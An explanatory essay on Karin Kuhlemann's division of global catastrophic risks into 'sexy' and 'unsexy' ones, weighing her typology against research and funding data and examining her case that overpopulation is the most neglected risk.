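# Karin Kuhlemann on "sexy" and "unsexy" global catastrophic risks

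## Who is Karin Kuhlemann, and what debate did her essay enter?

Karin Kuhlemann is a lawyer and population ethicist who divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2018) proposed that many of the dangers people commonly regard as threats to humanity's existence are sexy, and that we neglect the unsexy ones because of complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination rooted in hubris. She calls human overpopulation the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk.

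Kuhlemann calls a risk "sexy" if it is sudden, involves technology and fits neatly into an academic discipline. Unsexy risks are messy, build up slowly and come from the way people behave. Nathaniel Cooke, who summarised the essay for an online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good, gives asteroid strikes and hostile AI takeovers as examples of sexy risks and climate change as an unsexy one. The "creeping normalcy" of the title is Jared Diamond's term for harmful change that passes as normal because it comes in small steps. "Conceit" is overconfidence in human exceptionality and ingenuity, which makes some disasters hard to imagine.

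### Her work and commitments

Kuhlemann is Brazilian by birth and has degrees in law, politics and biology. Physical Attraction (2019), a science podcast that interviewed her about population, introduced her as a practising lawyer in public, financial services and regulatory law. Alongside her legal practice, she began a doctorate at University College London on the human right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies, which aim to lower the number of births.

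Kuhlemann asks what right people have to create children, where that right stops, and what a state may do at that limit. These questions are closer to a lawyer's than to what philosophers usually mean by "population ethics", the theory of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. According to HuffPost's *Karin Kuhlemann*, a contributor's biography from late 2017 or soon after, she was developing an interest-based account of the right to create children. Such accounts base a right on an aspect of human well-being important enough to impose duties on others, so the right can give way when it conflicts with other people's interests. The biography also mentions her attention to "risking" under unsustainable population growth, an idea she returns to at the end of the essay.

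She probably finished the doctorate, though this is unconfirmed. A public repository holds the abstract of a dissertation, *The right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies*, whose title matches her project almost word for word, but the record has no author, university or date. Stable Planet Alliance, where she is an associate for law and ethics, still describes her as a PhD candidate in its undated profile, *Karin Kuhlemann*. If the dissertation is hers, she concluded that the right to procreate is much narrower than most people assume, and that respect for fundamental rights requires suitable anti-natalist policies, contrary to the usual view that rights forbid them. Apart from the undated dissertation, there is no trace of anything she has published or said in public since 2019.

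Kuhlemann took on two voluntary roles before the essay came out. By the time of the HuffPost biography, she was a former trustee of Population Matters, a British charity whose vision, according to its *PM Magazine* (2026), is a world in which the human population lives "fairly and sustainably with nature and each other". She was also on the Board of Advisors of ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which looks for ways to feed everyone after a catastrophic failure of the global food system. The exact dates of both posts are unclear.

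Kuhlemann's role at ALLFED suggests that she is part of the field and takes sudden disasters seriously. But she was also already campaigning on population with Population Matters, and researching it for her doctorate, when she published a typology that treats overpopulation as the extreme case of an unsexy risk. This doesn't count against the typology, since people often notice that a problem is neglected because they work on it, but it is a reason to test the typology on cases she did not choose.

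Her list of works is short:

- "'Any size population will do?'" (2018) is a nine-page article against the aim of merely stabilising human numbers. It appeared in a journal on ecological ethics, whose author page, The Ecological Citizen's *Karin Kuhlemann*, places her in London.
- "Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit" (online 2018, in print 2019) is the essay on sexy and unsexy risks.
- "The elephant in the room" (2019) is a chapter in a book on climate denial and public relations. In it she traces how, from the mid-1990s, parts of the social justice movement joined advocates of growth and religious conservatives in making overpopulation a taboo subject.
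- "Long-term trajectories of human civilization" (2019) is a paper on humanity's distant future that she wrote with thirteen others.
- The dissertation on the right to procreate, undated, is probably hers.

Some writers who share her concern have cited the chapter. Bajaj and Stade (2022), in *Challenging pronatalism is key to advancing reproductive rights and a sustainable population*, cite it to support their account of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. They argue that governments there shifted their focus from family planning as a way to slow population growth to women's right to choose the size of their families, and that population dropped out of environmental debate. Both work for Population Balance, an advocacy group, so the citation is evidence of her standing within the population movement but little evidence of her standing outside it.

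### Why the field put extinction first

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The category is wide enough to include a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or a collapse of world agriculture from which people recover after a century.

Existential risk is a narrower category. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, which applied the term to risks that threaten either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world in which people live on for a million years under a permanent tyranny, or can never rebuild an advanced civilisation, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct. An existential catastrophe also need not be sudden. Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes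 into four groups, and only the "bangs" are sudden. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity loses its chance to develop further.

Bostrom classified other disasters by their scope and by whether their victims can survive them. Genocide is local but terminal for its victims. Humanity as a whole can endure moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity and recessions, even though they are global in scope. Bostrom wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind, even the worst catastrophes of that sort are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

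That sentence sounds callous, and the reasoning behind it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a quintillion people (10^18) will eventually have lived, a figure within the range that writers on the subject consider possible once people settle the galaxy. An action that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million then saves, in expectation, 10^18 × 10^-6 = 10^12 lives. Half of everyone now alive is about 4 billion people. On these numbers, the action is worth some 250 times as much as preventing, with certainty, a disaster that kills half the world and leaves the rest to recover. Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under that rule, a catastrophe that humanity survives matters only so far as it makes an existential one more or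 less likely.

The calculation holds only if lives that never begin count as losses on a par with deaths, and if the future is likely to be both enormous and good. People must be able to tell which actions shift the probability by one in a million, and in which direction. Civilisation must also recover from disasters short of extinction. This last assumption bears most directly on slow ecological damage, because a decline that permanently prevented recovery would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, however gradual it was.

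A research field grew up around these ideas. Cremer and Kemp write in *Democratising Risk* that its work includes identifying existential and catastrophic risks, mapping their potential causes and understanding their ethical implications. The Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director, and Cambridge set up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres distinguish three waves of research. The first was based on transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to overcome their biological limits, and studied the risks of such a future. The second grew out of longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the value of the far future, and had close ties to effective altruism.

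Researchers in the field were used to describing their subject as neglected. In 2013 Bostrom pointed out that a large database of academic literature held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Kuhlemann also complained of neglect, but for her the important gap is between kinds of catastrophe, and the risks that fascinate specialists get more attention than others.

### From Gothenburg and Cambridge to *Foresight*

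Kuhlemann made this argument to the field's researchers at their own meetings. In September 2017 she spoke at a workshop on existential risk at the Gothenburg Centre for Advanced Studies in Sweden. The workshop opened an autumn programme that Anders Sandberg chaired and described in the blog post *Don't Worry* (2017). Visiting researchers discussed the chances of nuclear war, whether schools should teach existential risk, and how to count future people.

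Kuhlemann presented the typology the next year at the Cambridge centre's international conference on catastrophic risk. The organisers had asked the field to examine its own difficulties under four headings: evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. A talk about which catastrophes researchers choose to study fits best under scope and focus. In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, the video of that talk, Kuhlemann (2019) argues that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or relabel them as something else. Unsexy risks, according to the talk's published summary, "may be far more urgent than some or all sexy risks". Even with the "may", including "all" sexy risks makes this a strong claim to put to an audience many of whom worked on those risks.

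The essay appeared online on 29 November 2018 and in print on 11 March 2019, so some writers date it to 2018 and others to 2019. It was part of *Existential risk to humanity*, a special issue of the futures studies journal *Foresight*. The guest editors were Catherine Rhodes and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped bring about the Gothenburg programme.

Four of the other nine papers are about AI. Häggström re-examines a theory of what goals an advanced AI would have, and Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg revisit the claim that superintelligent machines are a major existential risk. Roman Yampolskiy uses past failures of AI systems to predict future ones. James Miller considers how the danger of an unfriendly AI interacts with the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why we have seen no other civilisations. Sandberg writes about what happens to a society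 as its computers get faster. Two papers are about surviving a catastrophe: Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green assess islands as refuges, and David Denkenberger and colleagues estimate what it would cost to feed people if an asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war blocked out the sun. Torres surveys the century's greatest dangers. The ninth is the long-term trajectories paper, which has fourteen authors, including Kuhlemann.

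Hers is the only title in the issue that names one of the slow, behaviour-driven dangers. Ten papers are a small sample, and editors can print only what people send them, so the contents page is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, a reader who came to her essay from the neighbouring papers had just read about rogue machines and darkened skies, which are close to the standard cases of a sexy risk.

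### The order of the argument

Kuhlemann begins the essay with the cognitive biases that affect how people think about global catastrophic risks in general. She then questions whether existential risks are dramatically more pressing than other global catastrophic risks. Next, she sets out her typology of sexy and unsexy risks. Finally, she turns to overpopulation, which she tentatively describes as a "pattern of risking", an accumulation of conduct that imposes risks on others, rather than a single event.

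Kuhlemann's argument depends heavily on its step about existential risks. Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic can agree with everything she says about bias and still reply that researchers are right to spend their time on AI and engineered pandemics, whatever their motives, because those are the dangers that could cause human extinction. To answer this, she has to challenge the ranking that puts extinction so far above other disasters. She can accept that extinction would be worse than any disaster people survive, but not "dramatically" worse. The gap has to be small enough that other considerations, such as how likely or how near a disaster is, can make an unsexy risk the higher priority.

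## What makes a risk "sexy" or "unsexy", and does that explain neglect?

Kuhlemann's two types of risk differ in three ways, which don't always go together.

### The three contrasts

A risk is epistemically neat if it fits clearly into one or a few established disciplines. For example, an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Soil loss is epistemically messy because predicting its effect on the world's food supply requires agronomists, hydrologists, economists and experts on land ownership, each of whom knows only part of the answer.

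Sexy and unsexy risks differ in onset, or how quickly a danger becomes a disaster. Sexy risks take from a few hours to a few years, according to Cooke's summary of the essay. Unsexy risks often grow out of hidden damage to shared resources, such as the atmosphere or the oceans. This damage can build up for decades, and the disaster has no identifiable first day.

The contrast between technology and behaviour is harder to apply because it mixes causes with solutions. According to Cooke, advanced technology can be the cause of a sexy risk, its only solution, or both. Behaviour and attitudes are mainly causes of unsexy risks, although preventing them may also require radical social change.

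Kuhlemann seems to think of sexiness as a matter of degree, since in her abstract she calls some risks "comparatively" unsexy and overpopulation the "most unsexy" of all. But a risk can be both very neat and very gradual, so anyone ranking risks has to decide how much each contrast counts. Cooke mentions no rule for this.

Cooke lists home disciplines for three of the four cases below.

| Risk | Neat or messy? | Sudden or gradual? | Technology or behaviour? |
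|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Neat: astronomy | Sudden | Natural cause, technological cure |
| Hostile AI takeover | Fairly neat: computer science, neuroscience, philosophy | Sudden in the standard story | Technology, though people choose to build it |
| Pandemic | Neat: epidemiology, pathology, medicine | Weeks to months | Technology may cause or cure it; behaviour spreads it |
| Climate change | Messy | Gradual, perhaps with abrupt shifts | Behaviour, infrastructure and economics |

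An asteroid strike is neat and sudden, but it counts as technological only because people hope to spot the asteroid and deflect it. If hope for a technological fix is enough, climate change starts to look sexy too, since many people hope carbon capture or geoengineering will solve it. Kuhlemann could reply that the story told about a sexy risk has to flatter human abilities, and that most talk about emissions doesn't. But then the test depends on the stories people tell about a risk, which can change while the risk stays the same.

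A hostile AI takeover is a less neat risk than it looks, because an expert on competition between companies probably has as much to say about it as a neuroscientist. It also has behavioural causes, because people decide whether to build AI systems and how fast. Cooke complains that effective altruists were late to see AI development as a human process that people could slow down or stop. Some researchers also describe AI risks that build up gradually.

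Pandemics fit the "sexy" type best when someone has engineered the pathogen. A natural pandemic is sudden and falls clearly within medicine, but its course depends on how people farm, travel and meet.

Climate change is the standard example of an unsexy risk, yet behaviour and attitudes are only part of its cause. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which publishes reports on catastrophic risks, lists lifestyles and consumption among the drivers, but also an economy that depends on fossil fuels, in which infrastructure, capital, trade and subsidies all slow the transition.

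### How complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit lead to neglect

Complex problems don't fall under any one institution's responsibility. Cooke reports that unsexy risks are hard to study, communicate and fund, and that no existing institution can simply take charge of them. Universities tend to hire by department and funders tend to judge proposals by field, so a researcher whose subject spans six fields can look like an outsider to every panel. Ministries divide up their work in a similar way, so each can do its own part well while nobody is responsible for the whole.

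Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, noting that most government agencies deal with specific hazards rather than catastrophic risk as a category. But they also present climate science as a model for other catastrophic risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change regularly reviews the evidence, and its reports have helped to establish a scientific consensus and inform policy. So people can organise around a complex problem, although its complexity makes this harder.

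Creeping normalcy shifts the baseline against which people judge damage. In her HuffPost UK article *We Can't Tackle Overpopulation When The Time Comes*, Kuhlemann cites a United Nations estimate that soil erosion cuts crop yields by 0.3% a year. Nobody would notice that in a single harvest, because the weather changes yields by much more. If the loss starts in 2017 and nothing makes up for it, yields in 2050 are about 91% of where they began (0.997^33). A farmer who takes over the land in 2034 and compares the 2050 harvest with her first sees a fall of only about 5%, because her baseline already includes the earlier loss. Fertiliser and better seeds can hide that fall too by raising yields while the soil gets worse.

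Diamond used creeping normalcy to explain why some societies adapted to slow environmental change better than others. His explanation is an interpretation of history, which is weaker evidence than an experiment, and it works best for damage that people don't notice. It fits climate change poorly, because people can know that the baseline has moved and still do too little. Renn (2016), a German sociologist of risk, argues that politicians and society underestimate systemic risks such as climate change even though scientists have studied them closely and the public knows about them and considers them relevant.

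Kuhlemann explains conceit through two stories about humanity. In the "humans are exceptional" story, people are clever enough to solve any problem and get around almost any resource shortage. The story allows for catastrophes, but mostly exciting ones: a comet, a solar storm, a "God-like AI that runs amok" or a pandemic from a laboratory. Several of these present humanity as "too smart for its own good", which still flatters human intelligence. Cooke makes a similar point about films, in which punishment for forbidden knowledge and rescue by technology belong to the same kind of plot.

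In the other story, "humans are still animals" who depend on soil, water and a stable climate, and whose numbers can outgrow what these supply. In her HuffPost UK article, Kuhlemann compares human population growth to that of an ordinary mammal without predators. People who believe the first story find this disaster hard to imagine because cleverness neither causes it nor guarantees a way out.

This is plausible, but conceit is the hardest of the three causes to test. One funder may support work on AI because a story about brilliant machines is flattering, and another because AI seems likely to kill people. Since both fund the same work, a researcher would need evidence about what they believed and how they came to believe it to tell them apart.

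### The cognitive biases

Kuhlemann describes the biases in everyday language. In the HuffPost UK article, she writes that people struggle to think about the future, weigh probabilities and assess risks, and that they find it hard to care about people they can't see or identify, such as those who live far away or are not yet born. She also borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "apocalyptic blindness" to describe an inability to face the possibility that the human story ends badly. This is a philosophical diagnosis, and her article cites no experiment to support it.

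Psychologists have studied the other weaknesses for decades. Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, reviewed part of this research in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter that covers availability, scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy, among other biases. Yudkowsky considered the experimental results robust. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others:

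- Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. In 1979 Combs and Slovic found that people's errors about how often different causes of death occur closely matched the skew in two newspapers' coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. This does not settle what causes what, since newspapers may report murders more than suicides because readers already find murders more vivid.
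- Scope neglect means that concern hardly grows as the number of victims does. It has good experimental support, mostly from questions about how much people would pay or give.
- Short-sightedness is also well documented, including in how people prepare for rare, severe disasters.
- The evidence that people care more about victims they can identify is weaker. Researchers who repeated the classic experiments have had mixed results.

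Even a well-supported bias may explain only why people neglect global catastrophic risks in general, not why they would neglect unsexy ones in particular. Someone who can't feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion will underrate an AI takeover as much as a slow collapse of farming. Short-sighted people also put off preparing for sexy risks such as asteroids.

Availability might separate sexy from unsexy risks, but it isn't obvious which type it favours. A sudden disaster is easy to picture, but nobody alive has seen an AI takeover or an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, while hundreds of millions of people have lived through heatwaves and droughts. Jehn and colleagues describe the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's account of neglect, the "tragedy of the uncommons". Wiener argues that the most extreme risks are neglected because people have no experience of them,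 because an enormous loss of life moves people less than the details of one death, and because the law is poor at deterring such disasters. If Wiener is right, several of the sexiest risks should be among the most neglected, which is the opposite of what Kuhlemann's account predicts. Her account depends on films and novels to supply the vivid examples that experience doesn't.

Korteling (2023) supports Kuhlemann more directly, arguing that cognitive biases contribute to weak action on global warming, biodiversity loss and pollution, even though most politicians and citizens accept the facts. But an argument about environmental threats alone can't show that people neglect them more than sudden threats.

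### Which risks researchers study

The review by Jehn and colleagues is the best test, within existential-risk studies, of Kuhlemann's claim that sexy risks get more resources and air time. It circulated as a preprint in late 2024 and appeared in a journal in July 2025. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cite the same works, dropped those with little or no link to the rest, and removed groups about other subjects, such as the danger an illness poses to a single patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

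The field grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI accounted for around a quarter of publications each year, and climate change for slightly less. Pandemics had their own cluster, as did food security and resilience, but nuclear war did not. There was little work on asteroids or ecological collapse.

Kuhlemann's typology partly fits this pattern. As it predicts, AI is the most studied risk and hardly anyone in the field studies ecological collapse, a gap the reviewers found striking given how likely and how large the consequences of collapse could be. But the typology would not predict that climate change comes a close second. It would also predict more work on asteroids and nuclear war, since both are sudden and closely connected with technology.

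The reviewers offer more mundane explanations. Nuclear war and ecological collapse both had large research communities before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, so specialists didn't need the new terms. AI risk and the terms became prominent at about the same time. Researchers have shown that a major asteroid impact is unlikely any time soon, and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter.

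Kuhlemann's point about relabelling is a partial answer. It describes ecological collapse well, because there is plenty of research on the collapse but little of it treats it as a global catastrophic risk. However, the same is true of nuclear war, which weakens her answer.

The counts may also understate AI's lead over climate change. Jehn and colleagues note that much of the technical work on AI risk appears on online forums, which their database does not cover. Writers on climate change sometimes use "existential risk" for a threat to one community or even one person, which can put papers into the climate cluster that have little to do with a global catastrophe. Accurate counts would therefore probably support Kuhlemann's view somewhat more than the published ones do.

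The evidence that sudden events attract researchers' attention is better. In 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same. The reviewers suggest that researchers had switched topics.

### Where the money goes

Funding within the field leans further towards AI. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, had by December 2021 given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk. Not all of the AI money went to work on existential risk. Still, AI received nearly twice as much as biosecurity, which is also mostly about a sexy risk.

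The imbalance seems to have grown. A commenter who appears to be Jehn wrote that a large part of all funding for catastrophic risk now goes to AI, and that ALLFED was having to cut many of its programmes. The comment is below an online summary that shares the review's title, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. Jehn works for ALLFED and so has a stake in where the funding goes.

The shift in funding towards AI also fits Kuhlemann's typology poorly. The disasters that ALLFED plans for, such as nuclear wars and volcanic eruptions, are sudden, and many of its remedies are technological. These risks are fairly sexy by Kuhlemann's tests, yet work on them is losing money to AI as well. The commenter attributes this to many people thinking that AI risk is imminent. If funders are right about that, the shift is a reasonable response to danger. Even if they are wrong, they could have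 misjudged the timing without being drawn to neat or flattering problems.

Outside existential-risk studies, the order is quite different. Climate change is the subject of treaties, ministries and annual summits, and attracts a large share of the world's energy investment. On any ordinary count, it receives far more money than AI safety, although recent totals are hard to compare because it is unclear whether profitable solar farms and AI companies' safety teams should count as spending on catastrophic risk.

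Climate change also gets plenty of attention. A survey of risk reports by the World Academy of Art and Science shows that the Global Challenges Foundation put climate change first and biodiversity collapse second in its report for 2026. In *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes the opposite complaint to Kuhlemann's. He recalls a 2015 comparison of the number of papers on climate change with the numbers on asteroid impacts, pandemics, supervolcanoes and the discovery of alien life, and suggests that academics had paid too little attention to pandemics.

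Other evidence from outside the field supports Kuhlemann. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, called dangers such as species extinction and soil erosion "slow problems" and observed that people see them in the news only occasionally. So climate change may be an exception among gradual risks, one that took decades of campaigning and scientific work to become famous.

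A risk can get a great deal of attention and still be neglected, in the sense that it gets too few resources for the danger it poses. This may be true of climate change. Kuhlemann can defend the claim that unsexy risks are neglected in this sense, but only with an estimate of how dangerous each risk is, which counts of papers or dollars don't provide.

### Explanation or label?

The typology explains neglect only if its features make a difference that other causes don't account for. The Wilson Center's slow problems include decaying bridges and water pipes, which offer a small test. The decay is gradual but epistemically neat, because civil engineers understand it well. If governments neglect bridges anyway, slowness can lead to neglect without messiness. Bridges are not a global catastrophic risk, but a mechanism that affects how politicians treat them should also affect how politicians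 treat catastrophic risks.

The ozone layer suggests a different cause of neglect. The damage built up gradually and out of sight, yet in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Relatively few companies made them, and substitutes were feasible. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up, and the Global Challenges Foundation emphasises the capital and subsidies that support them. A company that profits from oil has a reason to delay action even if its managers see the danger. Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit do not cover this kind of self-interest.

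The typology therefore explains why gradual problems are hard to notice and organise around more convincingly than it predicts which risks people will neglect. Of the three causes, the shifting baseline and the missing institution have the clearest mechanisms, and conceit has the least evidence behind it. A fair test would compare risks that experts consider equally dangerous but that differ in sexiness. Overpopulation, Kuhlemann's main example, would be hard to include because experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and an observer can't easily tell people who neglect a danger from people who don't believe in it.

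## Why does she call overpopulation the most neglected catastrophic risk?

Kuhlemann defines a population as too large if natural systems can't sustain it over time, however well people are living now. She thinks the world passed that point some time ago. She argues this at most length in "'Any size population will do?'" (Kuhlemann, 2018), where she rejects a stable population as a goal. She returned to the argument in a 2020 television interview, which the environmental media company EarthX (2024) later reposted.

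### The argument in four steps

1. More people put more demand on soil, water, fisheries and the atmosphere, whatever their wealth and technology.
2. Today's population already demands more than these systems can supply indefinitely.
3. People can live comfortably for now because they are using up the stock.
4. Much of the harm will fall on people who had no say in the matter.

The first step in Kuhlemann's argument uses the formula impact = population × affluence × technology, which Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren made famous in the 1970s. She points out that affluence and technology can either raise or lower impact. A richer society consumes more but can also afford cleaner methods. A better pump saves labour but empties the well faster, and greater efficiency sometimes raises the total use of a resource, which economists call Jevons' paradox. But at any given level of affluence and technology,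 fewer people always do less damage.

For the second step, Kuhlemann lists symptoms. About 30% of fisheries are overfished and a further 60% are "fully fished", while 1.4 billion people live in places that use groundwater faster than it refills. The fisheries evidence is weaker than it sounds, because fleets catch "fully fished" stocks at about the maximum sustainable rate, so only the 30% counts as overshoot. The symptoms show that people are using resources unsustainably, but this could be because there are too many people or because of how they live.

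Kuhlemann uses a definition from Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who judged overpopulation by how the people in a place actually behave, rather than by how a better-behaved population might. If the Earth could support ten billion frugal vegetarians but people refuse to live that way, then ten billion is too many. Her argument therefore depends largely on whether it is easier to change what people consume or how many children they have. In the EarthX interview, Kuhlemann said that giving up meat and cheese means overriding a real pleasure, whereas most people who have a choice don't naturally want a large family.

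To explain the third step, Kuhlemann imagines in her HuffPost UK article that she has £1,000 to last a month and spends it all in one weekend. She would be well off for those two days, but she would be spending £500 a day when her budget allows about £33. She accepts that billions of people are better fed than their ancestors were, but replies that this likewise doesn't show whether they are living within their means.

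Her figures for farming show how this might work. Soil erosion reduces crop yields by 0.3% a year, which would add up to a little over 9% by 2050. She rounds this to 10%. She expects global warming to reduce yields by another 10% over the same period, and the population to grow by two billion. Yields would then be about 82% of their 2017 level (0.906 × 0.9), with 9.5 billion people to feed instead of 7.5 billion. On the same area of farmland, food per person would fall by about 36%, and population growth would account for slightly more than half of that fall.

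That result assumes nothing else changes. To offset it, farmers would have to raise yields by about 1.35% a year through better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, which is close to how fast world cereal yields have grown since 1990. The recorded growth already reflects any erosion at the time, so subtracting erosion from that trend would count some of the damage twice. Kuhlemann's forecast therefore depends on yields growing more slowly in future. She expects this because she thinks the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and fertiliser from the 1960s, used up the easy gains, and because climate change could halve the yields of some staple crops.

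In the interview she also made the more alarming claim that the soil has perhaps 65 years' worth of crop production left. This doesn't fit her own figure of 0.3% a year, since erosion at that rate would leave yields at 82% of their starting level after 65 years.

The fourth step makes this a moral argument. Kuhlemann thinks the harms of population growth are usually worse for the young than for the generation whose choices caused it. The poorest people are also highly vulnerable, since many of them depend on wild fish and game when crops fail or they can't find work. She counts the loss of other species as a wrong in itself, but says the argument works even for someone who cares only about humans.

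### Numbers or consumption?

Many environmentalists accept that people are overusing the planet but blame consumption, especially by the rich. They can make a good argument from the formula. Suppose that over the 75 years to 2100, the population grows by a quarter and consumption per person grows by 2% a year. Population growth would multiply demand by 1.25, and growth in consumption per person would multiply it by 4.4. Even a large cut in the birth rate would leave most of that increase, so most of any reduction in environmental impact would have to come from cleaner technology or lower consumption.

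Kuhlemann replies that not all consumption is excessive. Billions of people need to consume more to live with dignity, and she says that if everyone alive today shared resources equally and sustainably, the standard of living would be "pretty miserable". This is a good reason not to rely on lower consumption alone, but it doesn't show that population size matters more than consumption. It also makes her case depend partly on how well she thinks people ought to live.

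Her argument is weakest on climate change. Countries need to cut emissions within a few decades, but population, as she says, takes a very long time to change direction. She accepts that a world that had never relied on fossil fuels might have supported seven billion people or more without wrecking the climate, though she doesn't think it could have done so without wrecking ecosystems. Her argument is stronger on land, water and wildlife, because food and housing take up space even when the energy is clean.

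### Overpopulation as a "pattern of risking"

Cooke explains that disaster researchers use "hazard" to mean a potentially harmful phenomenon, such as an earthquake. Overpopulation fits this definition poorly because it causes harm through other problems, such as water shortages and failed harvests. Kuhlemann's term "pattern of risking" refers instead to the many acts that each expose other people to a little more danger.

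Changing "risk" to "risking" presents the danger as something people do to one another, rather than something that happens to them. This lets Kuhlemann ask, as a lawyer would, who is imposing the danger, on whom, and with what justification. In the stabilisation article, she argues that accepting a large risk is reckless unless an even greater benefit justifies it, and that reluctance to change our habits is far too trivial a reason.

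It also means that the conduct can be wrong even if disaster never comes. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered everyone on the road. Kuhlemann writes in HuffPost UK that things may somehow turn out all right, but that this wouldn't justify what we are doing now. So she only needs to show that the risk of famine is too high to impose on people who haven't agreed to it, not that a famine is coming.

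One birth, however, makes almost no difference to the danger. The drunk driver might kill someone tonight, but nobody can trace a failed harvest in 2080 to a particular couple's third child. Kuhlemann quotes Stanisław Jerzy Lec's aphorism that no snowflake in an avalanche feels responsible, but she says we are all responsible, including people without children. People also impose small risks on strangers when they drive sober, and we don't usually call that wrong. She needs a way to tell when a pattern of individually harmless acts becomes unacceptable, and who then has to stop. Her argument fits governments better than parents, because only a government can change the whole pattern.

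### Why a stable population would not be enough

Kuhlemann thinks slowing growth and stabilising numbers are both mistaken goals, though governments and even some population campaigners talk about them. The world has added roughly 80 million people a year since the late 1970s, even as the growth rate has fallen from nearly 2% to about 1%. She agrees that rapid growth is itself a problem for governments that have to keep building schools and hospitals, but the strain on a river or forest depends on how many people use it and for how long.

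She compares the planet to a bank account that is your only income. If it holds £100,000 and earns 3% a year, you can take out £3,000 a year forever. If you take £5,000 a year, the account is empty after about 31 years. Holding withdrawals steady at £5,000 doesn't help, because that is already too much. Waiting to cut back makes things worse, because after ten years only about £77,000 is left and the most you can safely take each year has dropped to about £2,300. In Kuhlemann's version you don't know how large the original deposit was, so you may believe for a long time that the money will never run out.

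This is a sound argument against assuming that a population is safe because it is stable. It supports a smaller population only if the withdrawals are too high and people can't reduce them another way, so the dispute about consumption applies here too. Kuhlemann gives no target population, and writes that nobody can say precisely what size is sustainable or when we passed it. João Abegão, an ecologist who appeared with her in the interview, said estimates range from 300 million to 4.3 billion, depending on how well people live and how much room they leave for other species.

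### What she would do, and how far she would go

Kuhlemann wants people to regard one child as the ideal. She thinks access to contraception is necessary for this but far from sufficient, because many people want large families or object to contraception on religious or cultural grounds. She supports educating girls and ending poverty as matters of justice, but doubts that either would bring birth rates down far or fast enough.

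She therefore puts most of her hope in social norms. Her example is Brazil, where her grandmother had nine children and nobody found it strange. Television soap operas showed families with two or three children, because a drama about several small feuding families is more interesting than one about two huge ones. Kuhlemann thinks viewers came to see small families as normal. Brazil was also urbanizing in those decades, so it is hard to say how much of the change television caused.

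Her position on coercion needs care, since critics and supporters could both easily overstate it:

- She endorses wider access to contraception, open campaigning for small families, and an end to pressure on people to have children.
- She denies that human rights forbid governments from offering incentives for smaller families or discouraging larger ones.
- She holds that the right to have children is limited and subject to conditions. The dissertation abstract, *The right to procreate and the legitimate scope of anti-natalist policies*, gives as a reason that each new child creates duties for other people and needs that they must meet from finite resources.
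- She does not call for a legal limit on the number of children, or for forced contraception, sterilisation or abortion.

In the abstract, Kuhlemann calls for "appropriate" anti-natalist policies but doesn't name any, so it is unclear whether she would accept, for example, a tax on third children.

People have good reason to press her on this. India sterilised millions of people during its state of emergency in the 1970s, many of them under pressure or by force. China limited most married couples to one child from 1979 to 2015. The philosopher Philip Cafaro, who interviewed her for EarthX, calls China's policy oppressive, but he argues in *When it comes to childbearing, coercion cuts both ways* that people have a responsibility to limit their families as well as a right to decide. Bajaj and Stade add that pressure to have children also threatens freedom and is much more widespread. Paul writes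 in *Autonomy and Overpopulation* that the philosopher Greg Bognar defends two anti-natalist policies that he thinks would increase people's liberty overall.

These replies work well for voluntary measures, which hardly anyone would call coercive. They do less to defend Kuhlemann's stronger claim that respect for rights requires governments to discourage births. The philosophical chapter *On the Human Right to Found a Family* takes the other side and defends a human right to have several children. It argues that the case for limits tends to rest on doubtful assumptions about matters such as the moral status of children and the value of being a parent.

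### What newer projections change

When Kuhlemann was writing, the United Nations expected about 11 billion people in 2100. She also quoted its low and high variants, 7.3 billion and 16.5 billion, which assume that women have on average half a child fewer or more than in the main projection. She uses the gap of 9 billion to show how much small changes in family size can matter. As she later explained, the variants aren't forecasts, so we can infer little from the 16.5 billion figure about what is likely to happen.

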